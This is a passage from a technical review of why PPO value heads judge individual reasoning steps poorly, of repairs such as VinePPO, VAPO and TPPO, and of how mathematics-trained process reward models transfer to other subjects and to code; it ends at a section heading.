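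The fixed-policy test also weakens the explanation that value heads do badly because their predictions lag behind a changing policy. But Futing Wang and colleagues measured changes along a single chain and didn't compare alternative next steps from the same prefix, so their experiment supports the finding of Kazemnejad and colleagues without exactly repeating it.

### Separating good chains from bad ones

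Value heads do better when the task is to tell successful chains from failed ones. Liang and colleagues took prefixes from their training data, sampled 256 rollouts from each and looked at how PPO's value head scored them. At the last position they examined, the value head scored a prefix from a successful chain above one from a failed chain 78% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

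It is less clear how much of that information concerns the reasoning, because recognizing easy problems also helps on this test when the two prefixes come from different problems. Suppose the policy solves half the problems 85% of the time and the other half 15% of the time, which gives a standard deviation of 0.35, as in the earlier example. A predictor that scores only the problem would then prefer the successful chain in 85% of such comparisons, counting each tie as half a correct choice.

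Liang and colleagues also removed differences between problems by comparing prefixes from several chains for the same problem, at comparable stages of the reasoning. They checked whether the value head gave its highest score to the prefix with the highest reference value. On a scale where random choice scores 0% and perfect choice scores 100%, the value head scored about 15% at the last position. This test should be easier than Kazemnejad and colleagues' comparison of five alternative next steps, because whole chains can differ much more.

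To assess small changes within a chain, Liang and colleagues compared changes in the prediction with changes in the reference value. The correlation was near zero for analysis steps and for steps that carry out a calculation or plan, which together made up about 90% of steps. Noise in the reference values would lower any correlation, but it doesn't fully explain this result, because a modified value head that also took other solutions to the same problem and their outcomes as input reached about 0.2. The modified head scored about 50% on picking the best prefix and 94% on separating successful from failed chains.

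These results suggest that a PPO value head can roughly estimate how likely a policy is to solve a problem, and can sometimes detect that a reasoning chain has gone wrong, but is poor at judging a single step. All three groups were promoting a replacement for the standard value head, so they had little incentive to look for settings where it works well. Still, they agree about single steps despite using different models, datasets and measures.

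### What poor ranking costs in training

PPO can improve a policy even when its value head ranks next steps badly, because of how PPO calculates advantages. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, PPO raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five competition mathematics benchmarks from 14.2% to 43.5%.

A setting called λ controls how much an advantage relies on the value head's later predictions and how much on the final outcome. With λ = 0, the advantage is the one-step difference defined in the first section. With λ = 1 and a reward only at the end, it is

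A = R − V(prefix),

where R is the outcome of the whole chain, 1 or 0. The prediction for the next prefix has dropped out, so PPO never uses the value head to compare one next step with another.

In the baker's problem, the tray step had an advantage of −0.35, because it lowered the value from 0.75 to 0.40. With λ = 1, it gets 1 − 0.75 = +0.25 if the chain happens to succeed and 0 − 0.75 = −0.75 if it fails. On average this is

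0.40 × 0.25 + 0.60 × (−0.75) = −0.35,

which is correct, but any single update may push in the wrong direction. A wrong prediction for the prefix wouldn't change which next steps PPO favors on average, because it would shift the advantages of all of them by the same amount. It does affect how noisy the updates are. It also affects how PPO distributes credit within a chain, since the advantages of two neighboring tokens differ by exactly the change in the prediction between them.

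Kazemnejad and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.95 to 1 and found that 1 worked best, as one would expect if changes in the value head's predictions are unreliable. With λ = 1, the value head serves mainly as a baseline, much like the average reward in GRPO. Consistent with this, PPO's average mathematics accuracy was 0.4 to 1.7 points below GRPO's in four comparisons on Qwen3 models, two by Liang and colleagues and two by Futing Wang and colleagues, even though PPO trains an additional network.

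Better value estimates help. VinePPO kept PPO's settings and changed only the advantages, and it was more accurate than PPO throughout training on MATH. Accuracy with the 1.1-billion-parameter model also improved as Kazemnejad and colleagues went from one rollout per prefix to three and then nine. VinePPO's extra rollouts made each training iteration take up to five times as long as PPO's with that model, and up to twice as long with the 7-billion-parameter one. But VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in a ninth of the updates and a third of the time with the smaller model, and in about 36% of the updates and two-thirds of the time with the larger one. It also used up to 112 gigabytes less GPU memory with the larger model because it has no value head.

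This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better ranking. VinePPO uses more accurate values, but it also credits each step with only the change in value across that step, whereas PPO with λ = 1 includes randomness from all later steps in each step's credit. The two differences are connected, because crediting single steps works well only if the value estimates before and after each step are good.

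VinePPO avoids the generalization problem by estimating the value of each prefix from new completions sampled from it, so no network has to predict values for text it hasn't encountered. This works for mathematics because the policy can restart from any point in a solution and a program can check the answer. Where restarting or checking takes a lot of time or resources, a learned predictor is harder to replace.

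### New prefixes on familiar problems

The value heads in these three studies failed on mathematics, the subject they were trained on. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained and tested theirs on the same datasets, and both Liang and colleagues and Futing Wang and colleagues used training problems for their main measurements. Only the text of the prefix was new to the value head. Futing Wang and colleagues also measured errors on solutions to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

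None of the three groups trained a value head on one subject and checked its predictions against rollouts on another. *Hista and Numca* comes closest, with prefixes from "diverse reasoning domains". Liang and colleagues and Futing Wang and colleagues tested outside the training distribution, but they measured the accuracy of the trained policies' answers. Measuring transfer between subjects would require comparing a value head's errors on a new subject with its errors on the training subject, using the same policy for both. If the value head's errors within mathematics are already large, a small additional drop in its accuracy on law or biology wouldn't mean that it transfers well.

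Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the value head's error grows along the chain because it relies on memorization. Early steps vary little and resemble the training data, so the value head can use what it has memorized. Later prefixes vary much more, and it has to generalize to text unlike anything in its training. They didn't test this hypothesis separately.

The same pattern could arise without memorization. Consider a predictor that returns 0.6 for every prefix of a problem that the policy solves 60% of the time. At the start its error is zero. By the end of the chain the true value is 1 or 0, and the average error is

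0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48.

The error grows because the true values spread out while the predictions stay the same. Liang and colleagues' results would fit either account. The mean squared error of PPO's value head generally increased along the chain and reached about 0.15 at the last position, a typical error of 0.39. The predictor that always returns 0.6 would reach 0.24 there.

Experiments with sampling temperature, which controls how random the policy's writing is, give some support to the idea that unfamiliar prefixes are part of the problem. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH at temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. VinePPO learned faster at higher temperatures, but PPO didn't benefit from the greater variety, and its training diverged at 1.0. Liang and colleagues did train successfully with PPO at 1.0, after first training the value head for 50 steps with the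 policy held fixed. They also used different models and problems, so comparing the two results doesn't show which difference kept training stable.

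## Why value heads fail on long reasoning, and attempts to repair them

PPO can fail outright on long reasoning chains. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, or reasoning chain), Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with common PPO settings. The model's solutions soon became much shorter and less accurate, and it scored 5.6% on AIME problems. GRPO, which has no value head, reached 35.8%. Researchers have attributed PPO's failures to the long delay before a single reward, the way the value head is initialized, and changes in the policy during training.

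### One reward at the end of thousands of tokens

PPO usually computes advantages with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which adds up one-step differences with shrinking weights:

A = δ₀ + λδ₁ + λ²δ₂ + …

Here δₖ is the one-step advantage defined in the first section, measured k tokens later. If the only reward R arrives L tokens later, the sum can be rearranged as

A = (1 − λ)(V₁ + λV₂ + … + λᴸ⁻¹V_L) + λᴸR − V₀,

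where Vₖ is the prediction k tokens later. The weights on the later predictions and the reward add up to 1.

The common setting λ = 0.95 comes from simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode. In language-model training, a reward 100 tokens away keeps a weight of only 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006, as Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *VAPO*. The other 99.4% goes to the value head's predictions. At 1,000 tokens, the reward's weight is about 5 × 10⁻²³.

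The same λ often sets the value head's training target, A + V₀. With λ = 1, the target is the outcome R. With λ = 0.95, the target for an early prefix consists almost entirely of later predictions, so training carries errors in those predictions into earlier ones.

Setting λ = 1 removes the decay, but the value head still doesn't learn to evaluate steps. Futing Wang and colleagues trained their PPO value heads with λ = 1, but the heads predicted the direction of value changes no better than chance. A chain's single outcome carries very little information about any one of its thousands of tokens.

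### A starting point copied from a reward model

A value head initialized from a reward model has only been trained to score finished answers. Yuan and colleagues found that it gives lower scores at earlier positions, apparently because the answer is still incomplete. Its predictions therefore rise along the chain even if the reasoning hasn't improved, and PPO treats each rise as an advantage.

Suppose the predictions rise by 0.001 per token for this reason alone. With λ = 0.95, an early token gets an undeserved advantage of about 0.001 ÷ 0.05 = +0.02, while a token ten places from the end gets only about +0.008 because fewer rises follow it. Yuan and colleagues blame this bias toward early tokens for the shrinking solutions. They observed the bias directly, and the collapse in length didn't recur when they trained the value head before starting PPO.

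A bad starting point can't explain every failure. In *Start Classifying* (2026), the value heads started from the same pretrained language model as the policy and trained for 30 steps before the policy began to change, but their predictions still became badly skewed later in training.

### A policy that changes while the value head learns

Each policy update changes the success probability that the value head should predict. *Start Classifying* reports average advantages on AIME 2024 problems at several points in training, from which we can calculate the average predictions. At step 30, the ordinary value head predicted, on average, 0.22 for chains that succeeded and 0.10 for chains that failed. By step 300, these averages had risen to 0.77 and 0.60.

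Some of that rise is appropriate, because the policy improved. But comparisons with 256 rollouts per prefix showed that the value head overrated prefixes that were likely to fail. A value head that merely lagged behind an improving policy would underrate them. Futing Wang and colleagues' fixed-policy test is also evidence against lag as the explanation.

Another possible explanation is a difference in problem difficulty. The value head was trained on a different set of problems, and if the policy solved those more often than AIME problems, predictions that were accurate on the training set would be too high on AIME. The experiment doesn't separate this explanation from the effects of a changing policy.

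### How value errors reach the policy

With λ = 1, as explained earlier, a wrong prediction for a prefix doesn't favor any next step on average. If the prediction is off by c, the error's average contribution to the policy gradient, the direction in which training changes the policy, is

c Σ π(a) ∇ log π(a) = c ∇ Σ π(a) = c ∇1 = 0,

where π(a) is the policy's probability of action a and the sum covers every possible action from that prefix. This works for any prediction that depends only on the prefix. PPO's limits on the size of updates make the cancellation inexact, but the main cost is noise. If the policy succeeds half the time from a prefix, the average squared advantage is 0.25 with a perfect prediction and 0.25 + 0.3² = 0.34 with one that is off by 0.3.

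When λ is below 1, the value head's predictions for later prefixes replace part of the outcome, and their errors can differ between possible next steps. From the baker's prefix, the step "80 rolls remain" has a true advantage of +0.20 and the tray step has one of −0.35. Suppose λ = 0 and the value head correctly predicts 0.75 for the prefix, but predicts 0.70 after the "80 rolls remain" step and 0.80 after the tray step. The estimated advantages are then −0.05 and +0.05, so PPO makes the tray step more likely. Collecting more samples doesn't help, because the value head makes the same errors every time.

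When λ is below 1, a value function can bias the policy update unless its predictions for later prefixes are accurate. Yuan and colleagues argue that any value function can be used without adding bias, but their derivation removes only the prediction subtracted for the current prefix. The predictions for later prefixes remain in the update.

In experiments by Futing Wang and colleagues, by contrast, PPO with λ = 1 raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 23.1% to 37.5%, even as its value head got worse at predicting whether values would rise or fall.

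### Five repairs

Yuan and colleagues call their repair Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), and an overlapping team at ByteDance extended it into VAPO. *Start Classifying* introduces HL-Gauss PPO, which trains the value head as a classifier. *SPPO* (Tianyi Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole solution as one action with one value. Futing Wang and colleagues' Tracking-Value PPO (TPPO) builds each prediction from contributions by individual tokens.

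| Method | Change to the value head | Task score in %, PPO → repair | Check on the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC-PPO | Pretraining, and λ = 1 for its targets | AIME: 5.6 → 41.9 | Loss and average values by token position, without rollouts |
| VAPO | The same, plus changes to policy training | AIME 2024: 5 → 60 | None; task scores and training curves only |
| HL-Gauss PPO | Classification into 101 value bins | Five competitions: 15.9 → 18.7 | Accuracy against 256 rollouts |
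| SPPO | One value for the whole solution | Seven benchmarks: 37.5 → 38.0, in Futing Wang and colleagues' rerun | Cannot rank steps, by design |
| TPPO | Running total of token contributions | The same seven: 37.5 → 45.9 | Accuracy and direction of change against 128 rollouts |

The rows use different models, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, so their scores aren't comparable. Four of the methods could rank alternative next steps, but none of their papers tests whether they do.

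**VC-PPO and VAPO.** Value pretraining holds the policy fixed, samples solutions from it and trains the value head on their outcomes. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, Yuan and colleagues' model scored 20.6% on AIME with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They suspect that 150 steps caused overfitting. VC-PPO also sets λ separately for its two uses, at 1 for the value head's targets and lower for the policy's advantages.

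In *VAPO*, the score fell from 60 to 11 without value pretraining and to 33 without the decoupled λ. The baselines of about 5% therefore mostly reflect how poorly PPO's usual settings suit long chains.

VAPO also adjusts the policy's λ to the chain's length l:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × l).

This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.9975 for 8,000. But the outcome's weight at the first token is still only about e⁻²⁰, or two billionths, for any long chain, so early tokens must get nearly all their PPO signal from the value head. VAPO also has a loss that directly trains the policy to imitate correct solutions, but it still scored 54 without that loss. This is indirect evidence that a 32-billion-parameter value head can learn something useful about partial solutions, despite the poor results with smaller ones. Comparing the value head's estimates with rollout results would test this directly.

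When Futing Wang and colleagues reran VAPO on smaller models, it had no clear advantage over PPO. VAPO scored 32.0% against PPO's 34.6% with 4 billion parameters, and 37.6% against 37.5% with 8 billion. But their PPO baseline already used λ = 1, and their summary of the VAPO rerun doesn't list value pretraining, the component whose removal hurt performance most in the original experiments.

In **HL-Gauss PPO**, the value head assigns probabilities to 101 bins covering values from −0.1 to 1.1. It is trained to match a narrow bell curve around the observed return, spread over two or three bins. Its prediction is the probability-weighted average of the bin centers. The policy update stays the same.

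On AIME 2024 prefixes, the average squared error of the predictions was 19.4% lower than with the ordinary value head. The error fell most, from 0.296 to 0.121, on prefixes with less than a 50% chance of success. But at step 300, the predictions separated successful chains from failed ones less clearly than the ordinary value head did. The average predictions work out to 0.54 for successful chains and 0.47 for failed ones, a gap of 0.08, compared with 0.18 for the ordinary value head.

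It also isn't clear why the method helps. *Start Classifying* attributes the gain to smoothed targets, and putting the whole target in one bin scored below ordinary PPO (14.9% against 15.9%). But splitting the target between the two nearest bins scored 17.6%, and widening the bell curve from one bin to two lowered the score from 17.0% to 16.5%. The best result came from a width of three-quarters of a bin, so the gain depends on careful tuning.

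**SPPO** gives every token in a solution the same advantage, which is the outcome minus a predicted success probability for the problem. Tianyi Wang and colleagues report that it clearly beats standard PPO and matches methods that sample a group of solutions per problem. In reruns by Futing Wang and colleagues, SPPO scored within 1.4 points of PPO in four comparisons, higher in three and slightly lower in one. A value head given only the problem thus did about as well as one also given the reasoning chain, which suggests that PPO's token-by-token predictions added little.

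**TPPO.** This method uses the log-odds of success, log[V ÷ (1 − V)]. By Bayes' rule, a new token changes the log-odds by

log [P(token | success) ÷ P(token | failure)],

where both probabilities are for the same prefix and policy. The arithmetic also works for whole steps. When step 3 of the baker's chain raises the value from 0.75 to 0.95, the odds go from 3 to 19, so this step must be 19 ÷ 3 ≈ 6.3 times as common in successful continuations as in failed ones. TPPO's value head outputs one number per token, adds them up along the chain and converts the total to a probability. It learns from the final outcome alone, so the individual numbers won't necessarily match the true ratios.

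With the policy fixed and the same loss for both designs, TPPO predicted the direction of value changes correctly 52.7% of the time, against 50.7% for a standard value head. On changes larger than one standard error, the figures were 53.9% and 51.1%. These improvements are real but seem too small to explain an 8.4-point gain in task accuracy. TPPO's predictions were also closer to the rollout estimates at every position tested on AIME solutions, so a better baseline may account for part of the gain.

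Futing Wang and colleagues present another result as evidence of better credit assignment: the advantages' signs agreed with rollout-based signs 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's did at the last four checkpoints. This measure is misleading because any prediction V strictly between 0 and 1, however poor, makes R − V positive for every successful chain and negative for every failed one. The rollout-based advantage has the same sign unless all rollouts have the same outcome as the chain, in which case it is zero and counts as a mismatch.

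The measure therefore depends heavily on how many prefixes there are whose outcome is already certain, and PPO's run probably had more such prefixes. At the last checkpoint, the rollout estimate changed between neighboring positions 67.6% of the time for TPPO and 48.6% for PPO. This 19.0-point gap nearly equals the reported 19.4-point gain in sign agreement, and the two figures are similarly close at the other checkpoints.

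### Plain PPO with full returns

PPO can train strong reasoners without an elaborate repair if it uses full returns. *VAPO* describes Open-Reasoner-Zero (2025), an openly released training project, as using PPO with a value model and full outcomes instead of GAE, which is equivalent to setting λ = 1. It reports that this approach performed about as well as GRPO and DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

The PPO baseline in *Start Classifying* also used λ = 1, along with value pretraining and several solutions per problem. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on five mathematics competitions from 4.6% to 15.9%, while DAPO reached 16.0%. PPO beat DAPO on mathematics with a code interpreter (37.5% to 33.4%) and on questions that required searching for information (44.9% to 43.6%).

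Results differ on which λ is best for the policy. *Start Classifying* and Kazemnejad and colleagues found that 1 worked best, but Yuan and colleagues scored 29.4% on AIME with 1, 41.9% with 0.99 and 41.3% with 0.95. Yuan and colleagues used a much larger model and allowed longer solutions than the other two studies. A larger or better-trained value head would introduce less bias, making lower values of λ safer. That could explain the difference, but the experiments differ in too many ways to confirm it.

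### Dropping the value head

Many developers use GRPO to avoid these problems and the need for a second large network. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) add in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that learned evaluators can be inaccurate, become unreliable as the policy changes, or be exploited during training.

If two of eight solutions to the baker's problem are correct, GRPO's basic formula gives every token in a correct solution an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and every token in a wrong one −0.25. A mistake that the policy later fixed therefore gets the same credit as the fix.

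Jung and colleagues restore some step-level credit with a few rollouts from selected points. A language model compares successful and failed attempts and picks out a passage that may have decided the outcome. Rollouts from just before and just after the passage then measure how much it changed the chance of success, and the passage gets extra credit only if the chance rose. On household, shopping and search tasks, this improved average performance over GRPO by a relative 9.9% with a 2-billion-parameter model and 7.1% with a 4-billion-parameter one.

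### Problems the policy never solves

GRPO and rollout estimates both need some successes. If all eight solutions to a problem fail, their average reward is 0 and so is every GRPO advantage. If all nine VinePPO rollouts from before a step fail, and all nine from after it fail too, the step's advantage is 0/9 − 0/9 = 0. At a success rate of 1%, all eight attempts fail 92% of the time.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested this limit in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model had to find a path from the center of a star-shaped network to the end of one of its arms. With three short arms, it initially succeeded about 20% of the time, and both VinePPO and a GRPO variant learned the task. With ten arms of ten nodes each, the model never succeeded, and neither method made progress. Giving VinePPO more rollouts per prefix and about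 five times the training time didn't help.

Prakash and Buvanesh also tried Setlur and colleagues' progress rewards, which measure advantages under a separate prover policy. With two provers that solved about 65% and 85% of the hard problems, 50% to 60% of steps had nonzero advantages. The policy being trained still failed, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too different from this policy, so steps that helped a prover may not have helped it.

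A PPO value head could in principle provide a signal on such problems by generalizing from easier ones, but Prakash and Buvanesh didn't test one. To reward a promising step in a failed chain, it would need λ below 1, because with λ = 1 the advantage is 0 − V(prefix), which can't be positive when V is a probability. The policy would then depend on the kind of value changes that PPO value heads have predicted poorly.

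Adding easier problems worked without any change to the algorithm. When half the training problems had five arms of five nodes, the policy learned to solve the ten-arm problems too. Problems with two arms of five nodes didn't help, because the policy learned to explore only two branches before answering. Problems with five arms of two nodes didn't help either, since the policy could solve them by looking up a single connection.

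## How well mathematics-trained process reward models transfer to other subjects

PRMs are easier to test on new subjects than value heads are, because the test needs only questions with known answers and several written solutions to each. Zeng and colleagues tested PRMs trained on mathematics in 14 subjects and found that they helped to choose answers in mathematics, physics and chemistry but made almost no difference in law or history. Transfer to code looks better, though the evidence is mixed.

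### Gains in fourteen subjects

Zeng and colleagues drew 150 questions from each subject category of MMLU-Pro and removed 41 duplicates, 23 of them in biology. They generated 128 solutions to each question with the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the main comparison, they used 16 solutions per question and scored each solution by its lowest step score. They then measured how much weighted majority voting improved on plain majority voting.

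The table gives their results for three PRMs. Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM starts from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and LlamaPRM800K from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and both were trained on the human labels in PRM800K. (Zhang and colleagues released a different PRM with nearly the same name as Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM, trained on filtered rollout labels.) VersaPRM is LlamaPRM800K after further training on all 14 subjects.

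| Subject | Plain majority voting, % | Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM, gain in points | LlamaPRM800K, gain | VersaPRM, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40 | +4.80 | +3.00 | +6.47 |
| Physics | 58.53 | +2.94 | +2.94 | +6.34 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | +2.00 | +1.80 | +7.46 |
| Business | 61.34 | +1.68 | +1.28 | +3.16 |
| Biology | 75.38 | +0.31 | +1.00 | +4.62 |
| Law | 35.93 | +0.35 | +0.97 | +7.93 |
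| Philosophy | 44.83 | +0.34 | +0.47 | +4.30 |
| History | 49.20 | +0.20 | +0.67 | +1.47 |
| Physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science together | 56.75 | +1.55 | +1.52 | +4.47 |
| The nine remaining subjects together | 56.69 | +0.40 | +0.86 | +3.31 |

Gains generally shrink as the subject gets further from mathematics, with some exceptions. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels gained 3.34 points in physics but only 1.73 in mathematics. Gains in business were larger than in most subjects outside the sciences, perhaps because many business questions involve calculation. The paper's abstract reports a 1.3% gain in law for the Qwen PRM, but its tables show a gain of 0.35 points for that PRM and 1.31 for the Math-Shepherd one.

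The figures for single subjects are rough. History and mathematics have about 150 questions each, so the 0.20-point gain in history is less than one question and the 4.80-point gain in mathematics is about seven. If weighted voting corrected 11 answers and spoiled four, the net gain of seven would have a standard error of about four questions (√15). The grouped figures are more reliable. The Qwen PRM's gain is about five questions across the nine subjects furthest from mathematics, which have about 1,300 questions in total.

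A PRM's gain in a subject can also be small because little improvement was possible. VersaPRM gives a rough idea of how much a PRM of this size can gain in each subject with suitable training. In history it gained only 1.47 points, so the Qwen PRM's gain of 0.20 points is little evidence about transfer. Law is much more informative, because VersaPRM gained 7.93 points there and the Qwen PRM gained only 4% as much. The Qwen PRM gained 74% as much as VersaPRM in mathematics, 46% in physics and 27% in chemistry.

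### Why weighted voting hides a poor PRM

A PRM whose scores carry no information does little damage in weighted majority voting. Suppose that 7 of 16 solutions to a law question give the right answer, C, that 4 give F, and that the other 5 are spread over the remaining options. A useless PRM assigns each solution a random score between 0.4 and 1.0, which averages 0.7 and has a standard deviation of 0.17. The expected totals are

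7 × 0.7 = 4.9 for C and 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 for F.

The gap of 2.1 has a standard deviation of about 0.17 × √11 ≈ 0.57, so F almost never overtakes C. Weighted voting returns the majority answer, and the PRM appears to match the baseline.

With the same random scores, best-of-16 picks C 7 times in 16, or 44% of the time. Over a whole benchmark, best-of-N with random scores is only as accurate as a single solution from the policy, whatever the value of N. If the PRM systematically gives high scores to a certain kind of wrong solution, accuracy can fall below that level, and it tends to fall further as N grows because a larger sample is more likely to include such a solution.

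Weighted voting can also hide how good a PRM is. Suppose four solutions are right and seven share the same wrong answer. If the PRM scores each right solution 0.9 and each wrong one 0.6, the wrong answer wins the vote by 4.2 to 3.6, while best-of-N picks a right solution. Voting protects more against bad scores when the scores are similar. When most scores are near 0 and a few are near 1, those few solutions decide the vote, and the two methods give similar results.

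Zeng and colleagues found that, with weighted voting, the performance of the open mathematics PRMs converged to that of plain majority voting in the subjects furthest from mathematics. With best-of-N, these PRMs did not beat majority voting in those subjects or in the four closer to mathematics. VersaPRM beat majority voting under both methods in every group.

A PRM's scores may be useful even if they don't beat majority voting. The four PRMs in Zhang and colleagues' comparison of label sources didn't beat it either, even on mostly mathematical problems. The right baseline for detecting any transfer is the accuracy of a single solution, which is what random scores would achieve. Majority voting is the right baseline for a developer deciding whether the PRM is worth running. A gain of zero in weighted voting is weak evidence on both questions.

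### Training on the other subjects

To build VersaPRM, Zeng and colleagues collected 5,750 MMLU-Pro questions outside the test set, up to 500 per subject. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions to each question. The researchers removed solutions that were too long or had no readable answer, which left 84,098. The larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct checked each solution for its first bad step. It found none in 36,935 solutions and marked one in the other 47,163. The researchers treated the steps before the marked one as correct and discarded everything after it.

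They checked these labels by hand on 30 questions, reading one solution labeled correct and two labeled flawed for each. They agreed with the label on 83% of the solutions labeled correct and 70% of those labeled flawed. They estimate that about 75% of the whole dataset has correct labels, and put PRM800K's accuracy at about 80%. The check covered only 90 solutions across 14 subjects, too few to show whether the labels are worse in, say, law than in chemistry.

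The labels also depend heavily on giving the labeling model the right answer. The prompt for the 70-billion-parameter model included the right answer, definitions of good and bad steps, and an instruction to label as bad any step that contradicted the answer. When Zeng and colleagues removed both the answer and the definitions, agreement on the solutions first labeled correct fell from 83% to 7%. VersaPRM may therefore have learned partly to recognize wrong final answers, as an ORM does. That would raise its scores on these tests, which all measure final answers, without making it good at finding the faulty step in a legal argument.

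VersaPRM was trained on all 14 subjects, with questions from the same benchmark and solutions in the same format by the same model, so its results also don't test transfer to an unfamiliar subject. A stricter test would leave law out of the training data and measure the gain in law. *ContextPRM* (2025), which proposes a different training target, trains on one subject at a time and tests on others.

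Zeng and colleagues checked whether VersaPRM had merely become familiar with MMLU-Pro's questions and solutions. They trained one version of LlamaPRM800K on only the mathematics part of the new data and another on a random sample of the same size from all subjects. The mathematics part has only 500 questions and 6,940 solutions, according to *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025), which reuses the data to compare types of verifier. Both versions were trained on questions in the same format and solutions from the same writer. In weighted voting, the mixed version did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it, so the variety of subjects must have helped in a way that familiarity with the format did not.

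The choice of starting model mattered too. A PRM built on the Qwen mathematics model performed worse than VersaPRM after the same training. The researchers attribute this to the Qwen model's limited general knowledge, but it was also worse in mathematics, where general knowledge shouldn't matter much. Another possibility is that VersaPRM has an advantage in judging solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct because it was built on that model. The trends were similar when the 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the solutions, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, since that model belongs to the same family.

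Zeng and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct directly on the 14 subjects, skipping PRM800K. This model was worse than VersaPRM in mathematics but about as good in the other subjects, so PRM800K's human labels added little outside mathematics once the PRM had some labeled examples from those subjects. They conclude that training on mathematics first can help a PRM learn from data in many subjects, but in this experiment it helped mainly in mathematics.

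The last test used solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. Because of the cost, Zeng and colleagues limited it to law, with 16 solutions per question. VersaPRM gave what they call a slight but noticeable improvement over majority voting and also beat the Qwen PRM. The plotted accuracies lie roughly between 67% and 69%, a difference of about three of the 145 questions. The result is encouraging for a PRM trained on an 8-billion-parameter model's solutions, but the improvement is too small to establish that VersaPRM helps with strong reasoning models.

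### Transfer to computer code

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, reach a more favorable conclusion about code. They trained one PRM on mathematics and another on programming problems, both starting from the general 72-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-72B. The mathematics data combined PRM800K and Math-Shepherd. They then used each PRM to pick the best of eight programs on four coding benchmarks: HumanEval+, MBPP+, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench. These are the average accuracies over the four:

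| Model writing the programs | One program, % | Majority voting, % | Mathematics PRM, % | Code PRM, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 54.1 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 60.8 | 62.8 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 | 65.2 |

The mathematics PRM did better than the code PRM in eight of the 12 combinations of writer and benchmark, tied in two and did worse in two. Many of these differences are small. For example, a lead of 1.8 points on HumanEval+, which has 164 tasks, is three tasks. The mathematics PRM's average gain of 4.7 points over a single program is more convincing, because best-of-N selection with random scores would have gained nothing.

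The average gain of 2.7 points over majority voting means less for code than it would for multiple-choice questions, because two correct programs are rarely identical, which makes it harder to count votes for the same answer.

The mathematics PRM may also have matched the code PRM partly because its training data had cleaner labels. Chen and colleagues filtered the mathematics data by keeping only steps for which several language models agreed on the location of the error. They describe no such filter for the code data, which a language model labeled. With equally clean labels, the code PRM might have outperformed the mathematics PRM. In that case, the experiment would show that careful labels in a neighboring subject can make up for a lack of labels in the target subject. That would be a useful result, but a weaker one than the "robust cross-domain generalization" claimed in the abstract.

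Chen and colleagues also looked for a common basis for the two PRMs' choices. They estimated how strongly each weight of a reference model contributed to processing each solution and compared these patterns across solutions. Mathematics solutions chosen by the mathematics PRM resembled programs chosen by the code PRM more than unselected solutions resembled each other (30.95 against 26.75 on their scale). In one example, solutions in which the policy reconsidered its work received higher scores. The resemblance could come equally from sound reasoning common to both subjects or from a writing style that both PRMs reward, whether or not the reasoning is right.

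In *Does RLHF Scale?*, a study of reinforcement learning from human feedback, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters on a mixture of mathematics, code and general conversation. The version they call a PRM had step labels from rollouts for mathematics and whole-solution labels for everything else, while the ORM had whole-solution labels throughout. Any advantage of the PRM on other subjects would therefore have to come from the mathematics step labels.

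In best-of-64 selection, the PRM consistently beat the ORM on 500 MATH problems. On LiveCodeBench and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the results were inconsistent:

| Size of the reward models | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | PRM better | PRM worse |
| 32 billion parameters | PRM worse | PRM better |

The differences may be mostly noise, because a real benefit from step labels would be unlikely to reverse in opposite directions on the two benchmarks as the model grows. On both benchmarks, accuracy sometimes fell as the number of solutions rose, which suggests that the reward models gave high scores to some wrong solutions. The pattern was much the same when a Llama model wrote the solutions. Hou and colleagues used only ORMs when they trained policies, because they had no step labels for most tasks.

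GPQA is hard for reward models in general, so poor results on it aren't necessarily caused by training on mathematics. *GPRM* (2026) compared reward models with 4 to 340 billion parameters, which scored between 0.53 and 0.59 on judging answers to GPQA questions and between 0.63 and 0.79 on MATH.

The two code results are compatible because the researchers compared PRMs with different alternatives. Chen and colleagues found that a large PRM trained on mathematics picked better programs than chance or majority voting. Hou and colleagues found that step labels from mathematics gave no consistent benefit to a smaller reward model that had already learned from the outcomes of code solutions. Even if transfer from mathematics is real, it may be of little use to a developer with plenty of programs and tests to run them on.

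### Missing knowledge, unfamiliar arguments or an unfamiliar format

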